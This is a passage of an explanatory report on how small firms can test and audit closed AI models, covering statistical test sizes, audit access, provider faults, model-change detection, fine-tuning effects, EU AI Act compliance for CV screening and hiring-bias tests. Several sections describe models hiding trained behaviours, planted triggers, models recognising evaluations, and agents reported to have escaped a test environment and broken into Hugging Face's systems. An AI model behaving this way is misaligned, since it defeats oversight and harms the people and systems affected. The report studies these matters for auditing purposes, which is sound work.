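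*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of evidence in AI audits, treats access through an interface as the minimum an auditor needs. The advantages it gives are that queries are easy to repeat, the results reflect how the system really behaves, and the tests do not depend on how the model works inside. A firm can therefore run the same letters through three suppliers' models before it chooses one.

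One run of a safety test is not enough. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) put the same 440 unsafe requests to the same models five times. The scores varied enough that two researchers who each ran the test once could, by chance, have drawn different conclusions.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the software handles all 300 letters without a dangerous error, such as rating a gas leak 1. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%. When *p* is small, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 3/*n*, so the bound for 300 letters is about 1%.

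| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a test of 300 letters cannot show that. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Comparing two groups takes more tests than most people expect. Suppose the software marks 50% of fluent letters as urgent but only 45% of clumsy ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the firm needs about 1,560 letters in each group, calculated as (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05². With 300 in each group, it would probably miss the difference.

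Matched pairs reduce the number needed, because both versions of a letter describe the same fault. If the software marks only the fluent version as urgent in 8% of pairs and only the clumsy version in 3%, the difference is again five percentage points, but about 340 pairs are enough to detect it. The size of the reduction depends on how often the two ratings differ.

All of these figures depend on the test cases being independent and typical of real use, which they rarely are. A firm short of letters may write 30 and ask a language model for ten variations on each. If the variations of one letter tend to succeed or fail together, the firm learns little more from the 300 tests than it would from 30, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%. Staff also write tidier letters than tenants do, and tend to cover problems they have already fixed. A random sample of real letters avoids most of this,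 but only for the season, buildings and tenants it came from.

### Rare triggers

If a firm tests a model on letters collected in July, hardly any will mention frozen pipes, but in a cold January a fifth of all letters might. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses this kind of gap, where a model behaves well except on trigger inputs that are rare in testing and common in use.

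Suppose one in 10,000 test letters mentions frozen pipes, but 20% of January letters do, and the product might fail on every such letter. There is a 97% chance that none of 300 test letters mentions frozen pipes, so a product with the fault and one without it would almost certainly produce the same test results. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the January failure rate from those results must then be wrong by about five percentage points on average across the two products.

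The firm can fix this example by thinking of winter, but it cannot guess a trigger unconnected to anything it knows. If triggers are scattered randomly among the possible inputs, choosing each question based on earlier answers does not improve the odds of hitting one. Srivastava also shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone with a secret key could build in a trigger that no feasible amount of testing would find. These worst-case proofs establish that passing a black-box test cannot rule out such behaviour, but they give no reason to think that any particular commercial model has it.

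Model makers also have trouble measuring rare events. OpenAI simulates real use to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that these estimates become imprecise when the misbehaviour is rare enough. The paper's own method, RARETRAP, searches for the kinds of prompt that lead to severe behaviour and estimates how probable those prompts are. It needs only prompts and responses, so a customer could in principle use it on a closed model, but the estimate still depends on a separate model of what users are likely to write.

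### Questions the model has seen, and tests it recognises

A firm cannot tell from outputs alone how much of a model's high score comes from memorization, and model makers seldom disclose how much the test questions overlap with the training data. The firm's own unpublished letters are therefore better test material for it than a famous benchmark. They become less useful if the contract lets the model provider keep customers' inputs and train on them, so the firm should check the contract and save some letters for later tests.

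A model may also respond differently because something in a conversation suggests a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The study used 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

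These scores measure an ability that the researchers deliberately drew out. They do not show that a model considers, unprompted, whether it is being tested, or that it acts on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models studied. A customer of a closed model cannot look at that activity.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hua and others, who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test and then made it behave normally by adjusting its internal activity. It also cites Knecht and others, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. Yet one outside evaluator declined to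 issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

For software that sorts repair letters, the risk that the model will recognise a test is probably small in ordinary tests, since a real letter sent through the real product looks the same whether or not anyone is checking the answer. Staged misuse is easier to recognise as a test. To disguise its tests, the firm can mix the test letters into normal traffic and use the same account and instructions, but it cannot confirm that the model failed to recognise them.

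### Does a serious audit need to look inside?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that outside auditors need more than an interface, and distinguishes several kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets and hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities | Better-guided attacks |
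| White-box | Weights and internal activity, with the ability to retrain | Stronger attacks, study of causes, search for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Better-aimed tests, faults traced to their source |

Black-box evaluation is like judging a program without reading or changing its code. A language model accepts too many inputs for testers to try a meaningful share of them, so they have to guess which ones matter. An auditor also cannot test the model separately from the filters around it. If a test reveals a fault, the outputs are little help in finding its cause. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the fault.

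They illustrate the value of deeper access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with only an interface can ask questions as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers, but this shows only whether the model flattered those particular users. An auditor with white-box access can check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes the two kinds of user. If it does not, the model has no basis for tailoring its flattery to their politics. Fine-tuning the model on a few examples can show whether a harmful ability that its maker trained it to suppress comes back. Access to the training data helps auditors identify test questions the model has already seen.

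Model makers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that deeper access gives more accurate results, but warns that an evaluator who sees a model's internal activity could reconstruct parts of the model. To reduce these risks, Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms on the maker's premises, confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors, and interfaces that run an auditor's methods while the weights stay on the maker's servers.

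Newer experiments complicate the case for white-box access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat access, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, was a black-box tool in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools for examining the models' internals did worse than this tool, and one reduced success to 22.3%.

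Black-box tools did best in this contest partly because the investigator often misread or ignored the output of the white-box tools, which better tools might change. The most successful method also requires sending the model raw text without the usual chat format, which the interfaces to many closed models don't allow. A small firm's position is closest to that of the investigator with ordinary chat access, which failed in nearly two-thirds of its attempts even though it knew there was a hidden behaviour to find.

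Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) find in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the value of access depends on the audit question. They trained small programs to do three auditing tasks and varied how much of the audited model each program could access, how many queries it could make and how large the program was.

- **Gaps between groups.** The programs estimated how differently a model treats two groups. More queries reduced the error by up to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by 0.03 at most.
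- **Faked answers.** A dishonest company returned the model's answer to a different question. With only yes-or-no outputs, the programs did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Each further look inside helped, apart from the middle layer.
- **Lies by language models.** On average across four language models, 100 conversations with a view of one internal layer gave slightly better results than 3,000 conversations without it. Mistral's model was an exception, because more conversations could make up for the missing view.

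The first two tasks used very simple models with five inputs, so the numbers will not carry over to a commercial language model. The reasoning behind the result for groups should still apply, because a gap between groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and a customer sees all the outputs. If the twelve-person firm wants to know whether clumsy letters get lower ratings, it needs more letters, and access to the weights would help little. In the task on lies, programs with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on other kinds, which is a warning for anyone who relies on white-box tools.

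Casper and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds only for some audits. Regulators who suspect a company of faking its answers need to see inside the model, as does anyone who wants strong evidence that it has no hidden trigger. Few outsiders have that access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide how much access third parties receive, and often give them only an interface. The British and American government institutes have had deeper access before some releases.

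Even a serious incident does not guarantee outside investigators fuller access to a model. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, with six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues report that the three could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

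### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three separate faults in the systems that serve Anthropic's Claude models made the models give worse answers, as Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains. Anthropic had not retrained the models, and customers were still requesting them by the same names.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | 4 September, with the last systems updated by 18 September | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
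| An error in the settings of some servers | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| A software update exposed a fault in a compiler, which translates programs for the chips | 25 August | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | The system sometimes dropped the likeliest next word |

The first fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

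Customers saw odd characters, or answers that were poor one day and fine the next. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like ordinary variation. On 9 September, Anthropic said in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had opened an investigation the week before and had resolved two issues. The notice said that one of them had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, but gave no figure. Anthropic published the full account, including the 16% figure, on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

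Anthropic has Claude's weights, logs and engineers, but it still needed weeks to find the three faults behind the decline in Claude's responses. Its regular tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different machines, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to a change made that day.

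If the twelve-person firm had rerun its 300 letters in mid-August, two or three requests on average would have gone to the wrong servers, too few for the firm to notice. At the peak, the average would have been 48. But the faulty routing tended to keep sending a customer's follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so one firm's test might have run almost entirely on the wrong servers and another's not at all. A simple check for Thai or Chinese characters in German replies would have caught the second fault without statistics.

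The firm's choice of cloud host would have mattered more than its tests. On Amazon's service, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults did not affect third-party hosts.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that customers use. In spring 2026 it had another such problem, this time in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product, but the model interface that other firms use was unaffected. One change, a new instruction to keep answers short, passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop on one measure. Small firms often rewrite their instructions, so they can damage their own products in the same way even if the supplier changes nothing.

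### Is it still the same model?

A firm can "pin" a dated version of a model by requesting it under its exact name, which prevents unexpected upgrades. Pinning would not have protected anyone from the faults of 2025, and it lasts only until the provider or host retires the version.

Researchers have developed ways to detect a change to a model from outside, using few tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses near-ties between possible first words of an answer. At a temperature of zero, a model should give the same first word whenever it gets the same input. But for some inputs, two words are so evenly matched that the answer switches between them. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that one of the two words stops appearing.

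To check whether a service has changed, the customer first sends it short random inputs, each three times, and keeps five that get differing answers. It records 50 answers to each of the five, then requests three new answers at every check and compares them with the record. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year on the mostly cheap services that Chauvin and colleagues monitored. They found lasting changes in eight of 53 services over 23 days.

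One of the eight cases had a public explanation. The host Together AI had redirected requests for an old Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion, and had announced this in its change log. A firm that did not read the log would have kept requesting the old model by name and received answers from the newer one. The eight cases do not show how often leading closed models change, because the sample favoured inexpensive services.

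The method found usable inputs on about 78% of the services the researchers tried. It failed on two models whose host hid their intermediate reasoning, because that also hid the first word. An alarm does not show what changed or whether the change matters for repair letters, so the firm has to rerun its own tests to find out. A check of 15 requests would also usually miss a fault that affects 0.8% of traffic.

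Other tests compare whole answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whether a sample of answers from the service and a sample from a trusted copy of the model could have come from the same source. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this test on unofficial resellers of well-known models. One reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed measurably from the official model's. A reseller that passes could still be serving a different model for other kinds of question.

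A host might also swap in a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that looks for individual answers the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in fees. When the researchers replaced 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest hosts in at most 7% of audits. In one setting it detected nothing, although it detected the same substitute 69% of the time when another host served it. The auditor has to run the advertised model locally to score the answers, so the method works only for open-weight models. Customers of a closed model can compare a reseller with the official service, but they can compare the official service only with its own earlier answers.

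For that reason, the twelve-person firm should save its test letters along with every answer, the date, the exact model name and the settings. When the provider announces that it will retire a version, the firm can test the old and new versions on the same letters while both are available.

### What fine-tuning can undo

A firm that changes a model by fine-tuning it on the firm's own examples can weaken the safeguards that the model's maker trained into it, even if the examples are harmless. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on each of two sets of ordinary questions and answers, with everything about safety removed. With either set, both models complied with more of 440 unsafe requests than before.

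One model, trained on the same data with the same settings, complied with 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the random numbers used in training. When the researchers trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, it lost much less of its caution, so the new content seems to cause most of the loss. They also ran a few experiments on GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, but could not easily compare the results with the others, because customers see and control little of how it is fine-tuned.

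In *SafeTune* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A firm that tested only the medical task would have missed the drop in refusals. Editing the model's weights could restore some of the refusals, though one clumsy attempt reduced them to 13.5%. A firm that fine-tunes through an interface cannot edit the weights.

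Other studies of medical models point mostly the same way. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, gave two fine-tuned models lower scores than the general models they came from, and the larger model's score fell more. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found biased judgments in 6 of 40 matched cases before fine-tuning and 13 of 40 after, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that fine-tuning made one family of models consistently safer and several others less safe. Fine-tuning evidently does not always make a model less safe, but a firm cannot assume that its own model stayed safe.

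In rarer cases, fine-tuning changes a model's behavior well beyond the subject of the training. Researchers who taught a model to write insecure code found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) reports the same pattern with other narrow training sets. Most of these sets contained some text written by AI, and it is not known whether a firm's human-written records, such as 40,000 old repair letters, could have this effect. The twelve-person firm should still run its misuse tests before fine-tuning and again after every round of training.

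### What a test programme costs

Model fees are a minor expense in testing. At the average prices of the services that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, 10,000 tests would cost about $7.40 if each used 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. With a model 20 times as expensive, they would cost about $150.

People's time costs far more. A first round for the housing software might look like this, with invented but plausible times:

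| Task | Working time |
|---|---|
| Two housing officers each rate 300 letters, at three minutes a letter | 30 hours |
| Someone checks 350 matched pairs in fluent and clumsy German, at two minutes a pair | 12 hours |
| Someone holds 100 conversations that imitate misuse, at 15 minutes each | 25 hours |

The total of 67 hours is less than two weeks' work for one person. Later rounds take less time because the firm can reuse the officers' ratings and the pairs, and a program can compare the numbers. Someone still has to read a sample of the drafted replies each time. High-risk products also carry legal testing duties, which add to the total.

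This approach takes too much work when failures are rare. The firm needs 30,000 clean tests to bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000. The fees would be about $22 at the same prices, but reading 30,000 replies at one minute each would take 500 hours. The firm could have another model judge the replies, as Fraser and colleagues did. If that judge misses a fifth of the failures, 30,000 apparently clean tests support an upper bound of only about one in 8,000. To estimate the share it misses, the firm has to check some of its decisions by hand.

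Firms with similar products could share part of the testing. Ten companies that sell software to landlords need much the same test letters in clumsy German. A trade association could collect several thousand, have officers rate them and test each new model on them. It should not publish the letters, so that they stay out of training data. Each firm would still have to test its own instructions and filters, because the same model can rate a letter differently in two products.

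To check a model for hidden triggers, or for whether it recognizes when it is being tested, evaluators need more access than any customer has. One such evaluation could serve every firm that builds on the model, at a far lower cost per firm than if each ran its own tests through the interface. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators embedded in the model companies, who see a great deal, and many outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. Small firms could use the findings of both, provided the evaluators publish which version they tested, what access they had and when they ran the tests.

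## A CV-screening product built on a closed model

Suppose the twelve-person firm adapts its repair-letter software to rank job applicants and sells it to housing associations hiring caretakers and bookkeepers. Much of the code stays the same, but the product is now a high-risk AI system. From December 2027, the firm must show that it meets Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, even though the model that reads the CVs belongs to another company. Punzi and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to work out what evidence a provider in this position needs.

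### From CV to shortlist

The example product handles an application in five stages and uses the model without further training. Parsing software extracts facts such as qualifications and past jobs from the CV. A model then turns the CV and the job description into vectors, long lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The system scores each candidate by how closely the two vectors match, or prompts a language model for a score. It ranks the candidates to make a shortlist, and a recruiter decides.

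A single request to a language model can replace the first three stages. The firm sends the CV and the job description and gets back a score, such as 78 out of 100. This is quick to build, but the firm can no longer tell whether a low score came from a misread CV or a poor match. If it keeps the stages separate, it can at least compare the extracted facts with the CV.

The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, because they affect people's rights and their access to work. They are high-risk even when a recruiter has the final say. If 200 people apply and the shortlist has ten names, the recruiter may never look at the other 190, so the ranking in effect determines the outcome for them.

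### 94 requirements and 488 questions

Punzi and colleagues divided Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, into 94 requirements. They wrote between 1 and 22 questions for each requirement, 488 in all, for developers and compliance staff to answer together. Some are simple, such as which languages the product supports. Others concern faults that a small firm could easily overlook, such as whether an applicant can hide instructions to the model in white text on a white page, or whether the recruiter learns when two scores are too close to tell the candidates apart.

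Answering the questions at half an hour each would take one person 244 hours, or about six weeks, before anyone ran a test. Nobody yet knows whether the toolkit works in practice, because Punzi and colleagues leave trials on real products to later research. Applicants and civil society groups did not help write it. The partner was also a large bank with its own compliance team. A bank that builds a tool for its own recruiters knows who applies for its jobs, whereas a small firm with forty customers has to consider forty groups of applicants.

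Software could do some of the work. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 43 checks that run automatically before each release and during use. In two company products, neither of which screened CVs, the checks reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit with about 75% less labour. A check needs a pass mark, but the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Paul and Nandy therefore have the firm record each threshold it chooses and why, so that an authority can dispute it.

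### Who holds the evidence

Schnurr proposes what suppliers might share for Articles 9, 10, 12 and 15. The proposals don't cover Articles 11, 13 and 14, so the needs listed below for those articles follow from the toolkit's questions. The last column assumes that the model provider supplies what leading companies publish today and what the EU code requires, though a written agreement could secure more.

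| What the article requires | What the firm can produce alone | What it needs from the model provider | What it is likely to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 9:** find and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the product's life | List of risks and likely misuse, tests of the whole product | Risks the provider found, what it did about them, how widely it tested | General risk results, seldom about recruitment |
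| **Article 10:** use relevant, representative data and check it for bias | Documented test CVs, bias tests | Quality checks, gaps and bias results for the training data, if the article covers them | Broad categories of data and a public summary |
| **Article 11:** document the design, tests and limits before sale | System design, instructions to the model, settings, test reports | Description of the model and its version | A basic description |
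| **Article 12:** record events automatically | Every input, output, score and override, with the time and model name | Records of what happened on the provider's machines | Usually nothing |
| **Article 13:** tell deployers what the product can do and how to read its output | Instructions, measured accuracy, warnings | The model's known limits | A model card in general terms |
| **Article 14:** let people understand, override and stop the system | Override and stop buttons, trials with recruiters | Reliable reasons for a score | The model's own account, which may be false |
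| **Article 15:** keep accuracy, robustness and security at an appropriate level over time | Accuracy on its own CVs, simulated attacks, repeated tests | Performance by type of input, known triggers of errors, notice of changes | General test results and a change log |

The firm can do much of this alone. Schnurr accepts that a provider can in principle test the finished system's performance independently, though information about the model would help the provider find the cause of a weakness.

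Keeping complete logs is harder, because the firm can record what it sent and what came back, but not which server answered or whether a hidden filter changed the request. Article 19 requires it to keep only the logs under its control, so it does not break the law by lacking the rest, though an investigator may still need them. If Anthropic's faults of 2025 had lowered some candidates' scores, the firm's log would have included the odd scores but not the fact that requests had been misrouted. Schnurr suggests that suppliers disclose whether they keep such logs and share the relevant ones when the firm suspects a risk.

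Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout the product's life, which the firm cannot promise for a model that someone else maintains. The firm can plan only for changes it knows about in advance. If the original conformity assessment describes a planned change of model and the tests the new version must pass, the firm has a good argument that the upgrade is not a "substantial modification" and needs no new assessment.

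### After the sale

Article 72 requires the firm to monitor how the product performs in use. Some of the evidence comes from its customers, who know which rankings their recruiters overrode and which applicants complained. Schnurr proposes that the model provider tell the firm about significant changes, newly found risks and security weaknesses, and supply any patches. The firm should also have a contact at the provider for questions when it finds a fault.

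Under Article 73, the firm must report serious incidents to the national authority. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover a case where the product ranks applicants with Turkish names lower. The firm has at most 15 days to report after it learns of the incident, but model providers that signed the EU code normally have 14 days to answer a question. Even if the firm writes to its supplier at once, the reply may arrive the day before the deadline. The firm can file an incomplete report and finish it later.

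Schnurr points out that Article 73 does not oblige suppliers to help with the investigation, so any such duty has to come from Article 25(4). He suggests that suppliers tell the firm about incidents in other companies' products that use the same model, and that the industry set up a database of incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity.

### Changing one detail in a CV

The toolkit's questions on Article 10 include how the firm looked for bias before the sale. The firm can test matched pairs of CVs that differ in one detail, as it did with the repair letters.

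The firm could write 1,000 realistic CVs for the jobs its customers advertise and make two copies of each, one with a German name and one with a Turkish name. It would send both through the whole product and note which copies reach the shortlist. It would then repeat the test with two German names, because any change of name can alter a score, and scores can differ even when the firm sends the same CV twice.

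With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Pairs compared | Only one copy shortlisted | Split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German and Turkish name | 90 of 1,000 | 60 German, 30 Turkish | 3 percentage points |
| Two German names, A and B | 70 of 1,000 | 36 name A, 34 name B | 0.2 percentage points |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the pairs in which the two copies get different results, because the other pairs give no information about the direction of a bias. If *b* and *c* are the two numbers in the split, the test value is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*). For the German and Turkish names, this gives 29² / 90, or about 9.3. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about once in 20 tests, so the firm has good evidence of a bias. The second row shows that 7% of the decisions depend on which German name the applicant has, which is a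 different fault.

To find where the bias enters, the firm can give the scoring stage identical extracted facts with different names. If the gap disappears, the parser is probably misreading some CVs. If it remains, the scoring stage is causing it, and the firm can remove names before that stage. Changing the names will then have no effect on scores, even if the model still gives lower scores for a foreign school, a postcode or a career break, so the firm has to vary these details too, one at a time.

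### Bias in recent models

The largest of the recent tests, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), used the same method. It gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. Each model had to answer yes or no when asked whether to invite the candidate to a telephone interview for a real American job. For 13 of the models, the researchers also compared men's and women's names.

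| Model | Weights | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | Closed | 2.12 points in favour of White names | 1.92 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Closed | No clear gap | 5.80 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 1.04 points in favour of Black names | 2.12 points in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Closed | 0.37 points in favour of Black names (weak evidence) | No clear gap |
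| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Closed | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The gap in GPT-3.5-turbo was larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. No later model favoured White names. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in how companies train models to behave well first reversed the bias and then reduced it. However, the researchers did not test this explanation, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from before 2024 that they studied.

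A small firm's bias report applies only to the model version that the firm tested. If the firm had moved from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini and then to GPT-5.4-mini, its product would have favoured White names by 2.12 points, then Black names by 0.61 points, and then neither by a measurable amount, even if the firm had changed none of its own code.

An average can also hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap by race, favoured Black names by 3.01 points. It treated the two applicants differently in 3,643 pairs, which works out to about 2,180 decisions for the Black name and 1,460 for the White one. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in nearly a million CV summaries by four models. The name hardly affected the facts in the summaries, but it did change the praise and criticism, mostly in extreme cases.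 When another model made hiring decisions from these summaries, names made the results unstable in both directions, which a test of the average gap alone might miss.

An audit's design can also affect the outcome about as much as the applicant's group does, according to *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). Gao and colleagues used one set of instructions throughout, so their figures may not hold for a product that asks the model for a score out of 100. Tests with American names and jobs also don't show how a model treats a Turkish name in Graz. The firm should run its own test with the product's actual instructions, and then with a few variations.

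### What the pairs cannot prove

A careful test that finds no measurable gap can still miss differences in treatment, because it covers only the details that someone thought to change. It can also miss the effects of combinations. An older woman with a foreign diploma may fare badly even if age, sex and diploma make no difference separately. The number of combinations grows quickly, and five details with three versions each make 243 CVs from one original.

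Pairs of invented CVs also cannot show whether applicants with high scores make good caretakers. To measure accuracy for each group, the firm would need to know how applicants performed in the job, which nobody knows for those who were never hired. The firm can ask experienced recruiters to rate the same CVs, but the recruiters may have the same biases as the model.

For some checks the firm needs real applicants' ethnicity, health or other sensitive data. The European Union's 2026 amendment allows the firm to use such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under the safeguards that the Act already had. The firm may use the data only if invented or anonymised data would not be enough, must delete them afterwards, and may not pass them to anyone else. The ban on sharing is a problem for a firm that sends every CV to another company's model. It can keep a list of applicants'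 ethnicity on its own computers and match it to the scores later, but sending a CV that mentions a disability discloses sensitive data.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that language models share biases, so some groups are more likely than others to be rejected everywhere they apply. A two-point gap between groups may look tolerable in one product, but it does more harm if the same applicants lose out at every employer. No single firm can see this effect, because measuring it requires comparing many products.

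### Does the firm have to document the training data?

Paul and Nandy argue that the Act does not require a deployer, their term for a firm that builds on a closed model, to document training data it has never seen, although much of the worry about closed models concerns those data. The firm has to check that the model provider's public summary exists and document the data it controls, such as fine-tuning examples or documents that the product looks up. Paul and Nandy admit that an earlier version of their work got this wrong.

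Punzi and colleagues also apply Article 10 only to test data, and they treat the part of Annex IV on training data as not applicable. The amended Article 10 supports them, because its rules on data quality cover only the test data for high-risk systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models".

The wording leaves some doubt, because the firm trained nothing but its product depends on a model that someone else trained. The narrower reading, that such a product does not use a technique involving training, is more plausible. On the broader reading, the firm would have to show that a vast collection of text is representative and largely free of errors for the purpose of hiring caretakers. Hardly any general-purpose model could meet that standard, yet Article 25(4) expressly provides for AI models inside high-risk systems. Schnurr's list for Article 10 does fit the broader reading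 better, since it includes quality checks and bias results for a supplier's training data.

If it is right, the firm can stop asking for training data it will not get and press for error rates, known failures and notice of changes. Its test CVs then matter more, because Article 10 requires them to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. Testing the product on fifty CVs copied from the internet would be inadequate and create a legal problem. The firm would also have a reason not to fine-tune the model on its customers' past hiring decisions, because the rules on training data would then apply to those records and any prejudice in them.

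The narrower reading leaves applicants less protected. The model provider does not check its training data for problems specific to recruitment, and the firm cannot check that data at all. The Act's rules on data quality would therefore not cover most of the data that shaped the scores, and only tests of the finished product could reveal the resulting harm.

### Switching to an open-weight model

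If the firm ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would hold all the logs and control the model version. It could also use methods that estimate how much each part of a CV contributed to the score. Punzi and colleagues list several other kinds of evidence only for open models, including benchmark results and reports of tests after a model change. A customer of a closed model can produce both through the interface, so the advantage of an open model is smaller than their list suggests.

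An open-weight model's training data would often still be secret, and the model would not necessarily be fairer. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap by race, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B had no clear gap. Nghiem and colleagues found that names affected the wording of summaries more in open-source models. The firm would have to run the same bias tests as before.

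Changing the design may help more than changing the supplier. The firm could use the model only to extract facts from CVs, then score those facts by fixed rules, such as two points for an electrician's certificate and one for each year of similar work. A recruiter could check every extracted fact against the CV, and the firm could show exactly how it calculated each score. The product would lose some of the model's ability to recognise unusual but relevant experience, and it would still be high-risk. The scoring rules could also be unfair, for example to parents who took a career break, but the firm could find and correct that itself.

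## Explaining a refusal to the person refused

Tests on hundreds of invented applicants can show whether a product is biased, but they do not show why a particular applicant was rejected. The leading European ruling on that question concerns a credit score whose producer had access to the formula. A firm that builds on a closed model may have to meet the same standard with much less information.

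### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had rated her not creditworthy. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the score. The company objected that the logic was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against the company in October 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information.

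That information made little sense. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. She sued again. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave each factor and a year of scores calculated the same way, so that CK could check her score. The court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires.

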